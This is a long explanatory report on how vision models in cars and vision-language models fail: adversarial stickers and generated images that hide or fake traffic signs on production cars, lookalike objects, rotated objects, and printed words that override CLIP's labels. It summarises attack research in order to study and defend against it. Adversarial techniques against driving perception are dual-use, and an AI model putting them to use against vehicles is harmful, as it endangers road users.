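In their 2017 experiments, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so the classifiers did not have to find the sign first, as a car does. With semi-random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers made LISA-CNN give the chosen label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

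In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two off-the-shelf object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues thought the result was too clear to need a significance test.

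Lu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Cropping closely to a sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern always reaches the classifier at roughly the same size and in the same place. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern shifts about inside them. The two classifiers used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker probably has to change more pixels. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues call an attack on a sign classifier "of no particular interest in and of itself", because no application consists of labelling neat crops of road signs.

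That criticism of the original test is fair, but Lu and colleagues' own test was easy for the detectors, since nobody had designed the stickers to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Their version of YOLO had also been trained on COCO, whose only label for a traffic sign is "stop sign", so it could have missed the altered sign but not mistaken it for a speed limit sign. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

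Eykholt's team made such objects within months. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes posters and stickers, designed for detectors, that made them ignore a stop sign or mislabel it. So detectors can be fooled, though this is harder than fooling a classifier that receives hand-cropped images.

Much of the later work has still stayed in the laboratory. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests its stickers only on LISA-CNN, because that is the most common model in this line of research, and states that its ideas should apply equally to other models. The trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International describes a method that makes altered signs look naturally worn. Its developers tested it on eight recognition models and had near-perfect success against the lightweight ones.

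### Logos, advertisements and plain discs

Sitawarin and colleagues tried to make a classifier misread seven common logos as road signs, altering each logo in a different version for each of 20 signs. Their system looks for circles and could pass these logos to its sign classifier. On screen, the classifier gave 86% of the 140 altered logos the chosen label. That fell to 65% when the researchers randomly varied the angle, brightness and size.

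The researchers also printed two of the best altered logos as posters and drove past them at 16 km/h. The system gave the chosen label in 52.5% of the frames in which it detected the poster. For two coloured discs with patterns drawn on them, the figure was 96.5%. These figures are on the high side because the researchers picked posters that had worked well in simulation and didn't count frames in which the system found no circle.

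In one example from *Rogue Signs*, the short first version of this work, the classifier labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with 59% confidence, and the system discarded it. After the alteration, the classifier labelled it "stop" with 100% confidence. Most altered logos depended on knowing the model, though. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested them on screen with a second classifier trained on the same data, only 14% got the chosen label.

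Sitawarin and colleagues mention in passing that the classifier labelled plain discs of a single colour as traffic signs with high confidence. This is the most relevant result for accidental errors. It didn't worry them because the label changed with the disc's orientation and brightness, which makes a plain disc useless to an attacker who wants a particular sign to appear. An engineer who wants no false signs at all has more reason to worry, because a confidence threshold would let the disc through. To reject the disc, the system would have to detect that the label kept changing from frame to frame.

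Accidental errors of this kind also occur with real roadside objects. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a sign classifier with 41 labels, designed to run on a small computer in a vehicle. The classifier labelled a large, decorative blue board with writing on it as a direction sign, with 89% confidence. The board had the colour, size and shape of a direction sign, and nobody had altered it to fool a classifier.

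### Four cars on sale

A production car's sign reader is harder to fool than a laboratory model because its maker doesn't publish how it works. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early report of altered signs misleading such a reader. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025, reports the broadest test so far. They tested four car models on sale, using sign alterations from earlier papers that were meant to keep a car from detecting a real sign.

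The alteration had an effect in 2 of the 30 combinations of car, type of sign and alteration, a success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car. Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried six altered stop signs on it, and it missed two of them in all three runs each. The average of 6.67% therefore doesn't describe any one model, since no attack worked on the other three.

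The cars drove at only 5 miles per hour, and each combination was tested only three times. The researchers tried only to hide signs from the cars, not to make false ones appear. The two percentages also measure somewhat different things. For example, Eykholt and colleagues counted single photographs and video frames, whereas a car test gives one result for each whole approach to the sign.

### Sign memory

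Ningfei Wang and colleagues propose a cause related to that last difference. Three of the four cars had what they call spatial memorization, which means that once the car detects a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past the sign's location. This design is sensible because a lorry or a tree can block the camera's view after the first detection, and the sign still applies.

With such a memory, the car needs to detect a sign only once. To hide a real sign, an alteration has to work every time the camera looks at it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If $p_i$ is the chance that the alteration works on look $i$, and the looks are independent, then over $n$ looks

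$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

$$P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Suppose the car looks ten times. An alteration that hides the sign on 90% of looks hides it on all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. An object mistaken for a sign on 10% of looks produces at least one false sign with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. In a laboratory test that counts frames, the alteration would seem nine times as effective as the object, but on a car with a sign memory it would work about half as often.

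Designers could make the memory stricter by requiring two or three detections before the car stores a sign. With the same ten looks, the chances become:

| Detections needed | Real sign stays hidden (90% per look) | False sign appears (10% per look) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Each pair adds up to 100% because, in this example, the car registers a stop sign on one look in ten whether the object is a real sign under attack or a harmless lookalike, and it can't distinguish the two. As with a confidence threshold, a stricter rule reduces one error but increases the other.

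Sign memory probably explains part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%, but not all of it. The one car without a sign memory should have been the easiest to fool, but no alteration fooled it, and the car that did miss stop signs had a memory. Suppose a car makes ten independent attempts to detect the sign in each run, and an alteration has a 90% chance of defeating each attempt. It would hide the sign throughout all three runs only about 4% of the time. Two alterations did so, which means they must have worked on nearly every attempt or the attempts were far from independent.

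A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that the altered signs were made to fool the models in the original papers, not the unknown models in the cars. Sitawarin and colleagues' logos lost most of their effect on a second classifier, even though it was trained on the same data as the first. Ningfei Wang and colleagues could not look inside the cars' software, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

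### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The ten-look calculation assumes that the looks are independent and equally likely to produce an error. Neither is true on a road, and the two false assumptions skew the results in opposite directions.

Successive frames come from the same camera in the same light, and the sign has grown only slightly between them. If the model misreads one frame, it will probably misread the next. In the extreme case, the model reads all ten frames the same way. The 90% alteration then hides the sign 90% of the time and the 10% lookalike produces a false sign 10% of the time, as they would with a single frame.

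Ningfei Wang and colleagues measured existing alterations again and found that the chance of an error varies with distance. In a car that stores the signs it detects, this variation makes real signs harder to hide and false signs more likely. An alteration that always hides a stop sign at nine distances and never at the tenth has an average success rate of 90%, but the car will still detect the sign at the tenth distance and store it. If an object looks like a stop sign at only one of the ten distances, the average is 10%, yet the car will register a false sign on every approach.

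Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti-like stickers are a real example of this pattern. They caused LISA-CNN to mislabel the sign in ten of the 15 photographs, and the five in which the attack failed were all taken from within ten feet. In the seven photographs taken straight on, the label was "Speed Limit 45" at every distance from 40 feet down to 10, and "stop" only at 5 feet. A car with a sign memory would have registered the stop sign, so the formula would count the attack as a failure, but by then the car would have been level with the sign. The formula doesn't account for when the detection happens, and detection has to come early to be useful to a driver or a planner.

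### What this means for harmless lookalikes

A billboard, a shirt or a blue board that resembles a sign can only cause the second kind of error, detecting a sign where there is none. Sign memory makes that error more likely. If an ordinary poster had a 1% chance per frame of being detected as a stop sign, the chance of at least one false detection would be about 10% over ten independent frames and 39% over fifty. These figures exaggerate the danger, because fifty frames taken within a few seconds are nearly identical, and most posters will cause no false detections in any of them. The risk comes from the few objects that look like a sign from at least one distance, and a test that averages over frames will make those objects seem safer than they are.

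The memory also makes such an error last longer. A car that detects a "5" on a poster from thirty metres away retains the speed limit until it has passed the poster, even if every later frame is clear. Driverless taxis may work differently. Jason Carr's taxi drove on once he hid his shirt, so if its software had detected a stop sign, it evidently didn't retain the detection in this way. Dropping the detection would suit a sign that can move.

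### Making false signs appear on production cars

The four-car study left open whether false signs are as easy to produce on real cars as the arithmetic suggests. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested this directly, using an image generator to make pictures that detectors read as a sign but most people don't. The pictures can look like street art or a company logo, and the researchers say they could appear on T-shirts, advertisements or the backs of vehicles.

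The researchers tested two cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon, with each picture either in front of the car or to one side. One car couldn't detect stop signs, so the tests mainly used a 5 km/h speed limit sign. They also tested the other car with a "children crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each set-up, while someone in the back seat watched for the sign on the dashboard or central screen. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs.

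The result differs greatly from 6.67%, in the direction expected from the arithmetic, but the two aren't directly comparable. The cars may have been different, and the pictures came from a newer method that transfers better between models. In simulation, pictures from an older method made one detector detect a stop sign 98.6% of the time, but seven others only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time. The new pictures averaged 82.7% across all eight. Better transfer alone could therefore explain much of the improvement.

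Other results fit the memory explanation more closely. In outdoor tests with an open detector, a picture designed to read as a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues point out that a car with a sign memory would still show the sign at night, since one detection is enough. The timing of detection still affects how the car responds. In ten simulated drives, the new picture made the car stop every time, while pictures from older methods never did, mainly because the detector recognised them too late for the car to react.

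The two real cars displayed a symbol on a screen. Ma and colleagues did not test whether either car would have braked in response, and they tried only two types of sign.

They also studied which parts of a stop sign matter to people and to detectors, by generating pictures with one or more features removed. When the word "STOP" was removed, only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still found one 82% of the time. Removing the colour or the shape lowered the detector's rate further, to 69% and 62% respectively. They conclude that people rely mainly on the words and detectors more on shape and colour. However, there were only three pictures for each variant, and the generator had optimised all of them to fool the detector. With every feature removed, the detector found a stop sign 54% of the time. Still, the finding suggests that a shirt reading "TPOS" might work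 nearly as well on a detector as Carr's shirt did on the taxis.

Defences that filter the picture before it reaches the detector involved a familiar trade-off between blocking false signs and detecting genuine ones. One reduced the success rate of the false signs to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another preserved 97% of genuine signs but left 83% of the false ones working. Ma and colleagues think it more promising to train detectors to rely more on the words on a sign. This would stop them from mistaking a plain red disc or a piece of street art for a stop sign, but it would not help with Carr's shirt or the Tesla billboard, where the word was spelled correctly.

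## Overturned buses and rotated objects: familiar things in unusual positions

A classifier can misidentify an unaltered object when it lies at an unusual angle. A school bus on its side should still be labeled a school bus, so this is a covariate shift. Overturned buses are rare in training data because people mostly photograph things the right way up.

### Searching for positions that fail

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how many positions a classifier could handle. They generated the pictures with a 3D renderer, which is software that draws a computer model of an object from any chosen position. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, which were 20 vehicles and ten other things a driver might pass, such as a traffic light and a park bench.

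Six numbers describe an object's position and orientation. Three place it left or right, up or down, and near or far. The other three rotate it. Yaw turns it as a car turns at a junction, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. These numbers can change while the shape, paint, lighting and background stay fixed, so if the label changes, the position or orientation must be the cause. The cause can't be isolated this clearly in any of the road cases.

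The simplest search picks the six numbers at random, renders the picture, records the classifier's label and repeats. To make the classifier return one particular wrong label $t$, the researchers searched for

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w}))$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the six numbers, $R(\mathbf{w})$ is the rendered picture, and $f_t$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $t$. They raised and lowered each number slightly, checked which direction favoured the wrong label, and moved that way, for 100 steps. This reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts for a typical object and label, compared with 78% for a random search. The chosen labels were ones that the object had already received often by chance, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary labels.

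The main classifier was Inception-v3, the ImageNet model that mistook a microwave with a sticker for a phone. It labelled 83.2% of the renders correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, compared with 77.5% of real ImageNet photographs. At random positions, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time, and poor rendering can't explain those errors, given its accuracy on the upright objects. Brighter or dimmer light made little difference.

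Most of the wrong labels had low confidence, typically about 21%, but the correct ones typically had only 41%. Wrong labels with at least 70% confidence occurred throughout the range of positions, and the 30 objects together received 797 different labels of this kind.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested how far an object had to move before the label changed. For each object, they took 100 positions that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one of the numbers describing the position at a time, trying 100 random values. A new pitch or roll produced an error more than 80% of the time, and a new yaw 69% of the time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw. These figures don't mean that tilting an upright bus by 8° usually changes its label, because they come from the smallest failures among many tries, and the random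 starting positions may already have been close to failing.

### Errors in other models, and the attempt to train them away

The researchers then gave other models 1,350 renders of each object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it looks, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random positions. AlexNet's wrong label matched Inception-v3's in about one case in ten, and ResNet-50's did in about one in four.

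For 13 objects covered by both models' labels, the object detector YOLOv3 was right on 81% of the renders that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. So the two models tend to fail on the same positions. YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in only four of the bus's 1,350 renders. It scored 70% on a pair of jeans, but it has no label for trousers, and the researchers counted "person" as correct.

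Adding the failing positions to the training data greatly reduced errors only for the objects in that data. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with renders of the 30 objects, and its error rate on random positions of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects kept out of training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides, but little about how overturned buses or vans look in general. Thirty objects is very few, and the researchers allow that many more might help, but they think networks would benefit more from some built-in information about three dimensions.

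### How much of this applies to roads

A classifier should do better on the road than the 3.09% accuracy found in the random search. That search made an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, and placed many objects so far away that they filled little of the picture. Correct answers were concentrated among objects near the camera, so small size probably accounts for many of the failures. Vehicles on a road are nearly always upright and differ mainly in yaw, and the classifier scored 83.2% when the researchers varied the views that way. The scoring also accepted only one of 1,000 labels as correct, but mistaking a minivan for a similar car would matter much less on a road than missing it.

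Every render in the main tests had a plain background, so that the classifier couldn't use the scenery to identify the object. A real road might help a classifier recognise an overturned bus or mislead it further. To check that the errors weren't peculiar to rendering, the researchers collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and posed their 3D models to match. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of unusual views.

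Later networks were better at recognizing objects in unusual positions. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 of them in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* and found that accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when objects were no longer upright. The best network, trained on a very large collection of pictures, lost 14.5%. Changing an object's size as well as its rotation made every network less accurate.

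Deliberate searches still find angles at which models fail. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) used about 1,000 synthetic objects to build a test from the viewpoints most likely to cause errors. Every model lost a good deal of accuracy on it, including vision-language models, though larger models were more robust. A random test estimates how often a model fails over the positions it samples, while a search shows only that failures exist. Estimating a failure rate for real roads from either one also requires data on how often vehicles lie in each position.

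### Photographs of household objects in odd places

Real photographs avoid the doubts about rendering. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people in 2019 to photograph things in their own homes, such as chairs, teapots and T-shirts. Each person followed randomly chosen instructions on which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet labels. It has no matching training set, and its terms forbid using the pictures to adjust a model.

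On the shared classes, leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 did 40% to 45% worse than on ImageNet itself, even though the objects were mostly centered and unobstructed. Later classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap stayed large.

The photographs also varied in background and camera viewpoint, so rotation was only part of the cause. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds another possible cause. ImageNet classifiers are trained on pictures of a single main object, but a photograph taken in someone's kitchen may show several, and a classifier that correctly names one of the others is still marked wrong. The paper therefore recommends cropping each picture to the intended object before classifying it.

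The gap has since closed for the largest models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta vision model that learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures and picks the label whose wording best fits the picture. The model scored 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, the highest in the paper's comparison, and 85.4% on ImageNet. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the ImageNet test covers all 1,000 labels, but there is clearly no longer a drop of 40%.

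Smaller models still show a gap. The smallest version of the same model, about a twentieth of the size, scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on ObjectNet. This matters for cars because their computers must process many frames a second and may not be able to run the largest models. Further training on 22 million videos raised the large model's ObjectNet score by 1.1 points but its ImageNet score by only 0.2, perhaps because a video shows the same object from several sides.

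### People against networks

Unlike these tests, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also measured how well people do, testing 24 people and a dozen models on the same pictures. The 147 pictures were renderings of 51 kinds of object on a plain background, each shown upright and in one or two unusual rotations. The viewer chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

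The people first saw each picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, immediately followed by half a second of flickering coloured squares. The squares interrupt the brain's processing of the picture. The people later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on each.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
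| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With only two options, 70.1% is worse than it sounds, because a viewer who knew the answer for 40% of the pictures and guessed the rest would get about the same score. Small tilts did little harm, though. The five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10° from their usual position.

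The last three rows of the table are vision-language models from 2024, all since superseded. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched people, but the reason is unclear. The 3D objects were available online, so Gemini may have trained on pictures of them. A vision-language model also receives the two names with the picture and can check each name against it, which the vision-only networks can't do. Wording the question differently lowered Gemini's score on the hardest pictures from 95% to 91%.

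### What the extra time does

People were about 20 percentage points less accurate on rotated objects than on upright ones when they saw them for 40 milliseconds, but equally accurate when they could look for as long as they liked. Recognising a rotated object therefore seems to need extra processing. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may need longer to gather enough evidence from a noisy signal. Later visual areas may also send information back to earlier ones, and previous research suggests this feedback begins after roughly 80 milliseconds. Eye movements across the object probably help as well, but they start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

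The vision-only networks have no equivalent, because they pass each picture through their layers once, in the same number of steps whether it is easy or hard. They scored close to people who saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, but that doesn't show that the two work alike, because the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another and people failed on different ones. All the networks took a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people saw from the overall shape that it couldn't be one. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could do so from the fine surface pattern.

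The way the researchers chose the pictures made the test harder for networks. They rendered 180 rotations of each object and gave them to EfficientNet, the network that had done best in Abbas and Deny's comparison. They kept one rotation that it labelled correctly and, where there was one, another that it got wrong. EfficientNet had therefore already mislabelled almost half of the rotated pictures, and networks make many of the same mistakes. The wrong name offered as an answer was also usually the one that EfficientNet rated most likely.

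The researchers checked this by scoring the two groups separately. On pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0% and the best reached 82%, while people were still close to 100%. On pictures it had mislabelled, the networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random rotations, and weighting the two groups to match that rate raises the networks' average from 67.1% to roughly 76%. The selection therefore exaggerated the gap between people and vision-only networks but did not create it.

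### Average accuracy and consistency

As of late 2026, the leading vision-language models answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of them about pictures. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

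Average accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. For consistency, the researchers calculated the chance that four of the six answers to a question, drawn at random, are all right. If $c$ of the six are right, that chance is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has an accuracy of 83% on that question but a consistency of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 answers in a row are right.

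| Model | Average accuracy | Consistency over a family | Same, maths and symbols | Same, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, an accuracy of 97.8% would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Asking again about the same picture would rarely help, but a slightly different picture might, since families with any failure usually had only one failed question out of four. For a car, a new frame from a different angle would therefore be more useful than a second reading of the old one, although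 the benchmark doesn't test video.

People found the questions harder than the word "easy" suggests. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, and all four people who tried a question got it right in only 86 of 136 cases. Each person answered a question only once, so human consistency was not measured. Before the researchers removed questions that too many people missed, people did best on vision and worst on maths and reasoning, whereas the models did best on maths and worst on vision.

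### Why more reasoning helps little

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving the picture, most often from miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. This share is approximate because another model assigned the causes, though a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases.

Letting a model reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A maths question written in words contains everything needed to answer it, and a model can check each step against the text. With a picture, the model usually converts the pixels into features before it starts to reason. If those features merge two overlapping keys into one, the total will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

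*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples that fit this account. In one, four models had to count the rings in a picture that matched the colour of a marked ring. The right answer was 106, but the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171, and their written reasoning listed coordinates for rings as though they had measured them. In another picture, the made-up word "cirto" appeared in a jagged speech bubble, and all four models read it on every try as "grito", Spanish for a shout. Knowing what such a bubble should contain may have made the models read it less accurately. Su and colleagues caution that such examples don't establish how common these errors are or what causes them.

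Su and colleagues' benchmark has 2,876 questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them, but only 27.5% of those about counting. One right answer in three tries counted as solving a question, so the share it answers correctly every time would be lower. The same model averaged 96.8% on *Humanity's First Exam*. The difference is at least partly because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Neither score estimates how often a model misreads an everyday scene.

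*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) isolates rotation, which neither benchmark does. It tested 12 vision-language models, which averaged 87.8% accuracy at detecting whether an object had rotated. When they had to place the angle in a rough range, they scored 40.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. A self-driving car needs some ability to judge the degree of rotation when it encounters an overturned bus, because a bus on its side blocks more of the road than an upright one and can't drive away.

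The study also found some of the missing information in the models' internal numbers. A linear formula fitted to those numbers estimated the rough angle much better than the models' own answers did. So a model can give a wrong answer about a picture even when its internal numbers contain the relevant information. In some cases better training might teach the model to use that information, but the numbers contained less and less of it for finer angles.

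## Written words that override the object: the apple labelled "iPod"

A misleading word on an object can change the label a model gives it, even when the object is upright and in plain view. The best-known example, published by OpenAI in 2021, is an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" on it. OpenAI's researchers had found parts of CLIP, an early vision-language model, that responded to both a thing and its written name.

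### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has no fixed list of labels. The user types a list, and CLIP compares the picture with each entry. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes two networks trained together. One turns a picture $I$ into a list of numbers $f(I)$, and the other turns a short text $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. The similarity between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

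$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{f(I) \cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(I) \rVert \, \lVert g(t) \rVert}$$

OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million captioned pictures. Training raised the similarity of each picture to its own caption and lowered its similarity to other captions.

To classify a picture, the user puts each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a Granny Smith", and CLIP returns the label whose phrase is most similar to the picture. It computes probabilities with the same softmax function as an ordinary classifier, using $\text{sim}(I,t_k)/\tau$ as the logit for label $k$. Dividing by the small number $\tau$ enlarges the differences between the similarity scores. The phrases replace the fixed templates of an ImageNet classifier.

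CLIP learned to read text in images, although nobody set out to teach it to. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes its strong response to text to captions that repeat words visible in the picture. If a photograph shows a shop with "bakery" over the door, the caption may well contain "bakery" too, so a network that can read the sign will match the photograph to its caption more easily.

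### Units that respond to names

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in CLIP's vision network. Each neuron computes one number from the picture. To find out what raised that number, the researchers collected the photographs that raised it most, generated artificial pictures that raised it further, and fed in images of English words.

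One CLIP unit responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a face unit in an older classifier responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text. Another CLIP unit responded to both piggy banks and "$$$". The researchers sampled 50 units from one late layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers couldn't interpret the remaining 6%.

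### The apple and the larger test

Because the units responded so strongly to text, Goh and colleagues tested CLIP by putting wrong names on everyday objects. CLIP labelled a plain apple "Granny Smith" with 85.6% probability. When they put a note reading "iPod" on the same apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%.

These probabilities make the change look larger than it was. In the released versions of CLIP, $\tau$ is about 0.01, so probabilities of 99.7% and 0.1% require a similarity difference of only about 0.07. The picture may still have been quite similar to "a photo of a Granny Smith".

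To measure how often the trick works, the researchers also printed words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, eight times on each. They counted an attempt as successful when the top label changed to the one they had chosen. In the cases below, the words altered only 7% to 8.4% of the pixels.

| Word printed | Chosen wrong label | How they found the word | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
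| shark | Great white shark | Searching label names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |

The published examples made dollar signs look more effective than they were. Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper* describes a poodle, a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and vaulted ceilings that were classified as piggy banks, but the signs failed on nearly two-thirds of the 1,000 photographs.

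### Whether inspection foretold the failure

The units gave the researchers good reason to expect that written words could change labels, but the word "iPod" came from a brute-force search through ImageNet's label names for short ones that worked, as described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to observe that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the discovery that it was using text to classify pictures. It is unclear from the credits how much that discovery depended on inspecting units.

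Someone could have found the failure by trial alone, since the test takes only a pen, paper and the suspicion that writing might matter. Stanislav Fort ran a similar test soon afterwards in *Pixels still beat text*, pasting handwritten label names onto small photographs. When the names were correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%. Fort's test required no knowledge of CLIP's units, although Fort already knew about the apple.

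Inspection was more useful for finding words that aren't labels, mainly because it narrowed the search. A search through label names would never have included "$$$" or "meow". A wider search might have, and it would have been practical, because testing 10,000 common words and symbols on 100 photographs takes a million classifications, a modest amount of computation.

Searching for individual units can also miss what a model has learned. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no unit for the city. Likewise, finding no units that responded to written names would not have shown that written names were harmless.

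### The objection about the list of labels

CLIP could output only one label, and no label on the list described an apple with a note on it. It may have represented both the fruit and the word, and output "iPod" only because it was limited to one label. If so, the error came from the list of labels, and CLIP had not mistaken the apple for a music player.

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), Cheng, Xiao and colleagues tested this idea on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a wrong label printed on it. They first had CLIP choose only between phrases such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", then added longer options such as "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it". Adding these options improved accuracy by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one.

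This is strong evidence that CLIP's numbers can be used to distinguish the object from the word. It is less convincing as a fix, because the person writing the list had to know what the note said. A system could first run text-recognition software and add any words it found to the phrases, but it would depend on that software reading every word correctly.

Wording also can't explain the results for "trash" and "$$$". In that test, Goh and colleagues used a classifier trained on CLIP's image numbers and ImageNet's labels, without phrases, and text in the image still changed its answers. Wording therefore explains part of the problem, and the rest comes from how strongly text affects the image numbers. Ordinary training of a classifier on those numbers doesn't correct for this.

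### Whether the units cause the error

A unit that responds to the note might cause the wrong label or just be active at the same time. To find out, a researcher could leave the note in place, hold the unit's activation at its level for a plain apple, and check whether the label changes back. Goh and colleagues don't report doing this. In a related test on emotion words, they artificially raised a unit's activation while CLIP processed a blank picture, and the score for the matching word rose. This shows that a unit can affect the answer, but not which units did so for the apple.

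Examining single units may also be the wrong approach. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* found that a unit's direct effect on the output did not reveal its function. The informative effect passed through later parts of the network called attention heads, and was significant for any one unit in fewer than 2% of pictures.

Many versions of CLIP divide a picture into patches and keep a running summary of the whole picture, which they use to compute the final numbers that represent it. Attention heads move information around the network, and each one controls how much information it copies from each patch into the summary. If a few heads copy most of the information about written words, switching them off should restore the right label.

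To test this, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) first trained simple linear formulas to identify the object and the printed word from the summary at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the formula identified the word more than 99% of the time.

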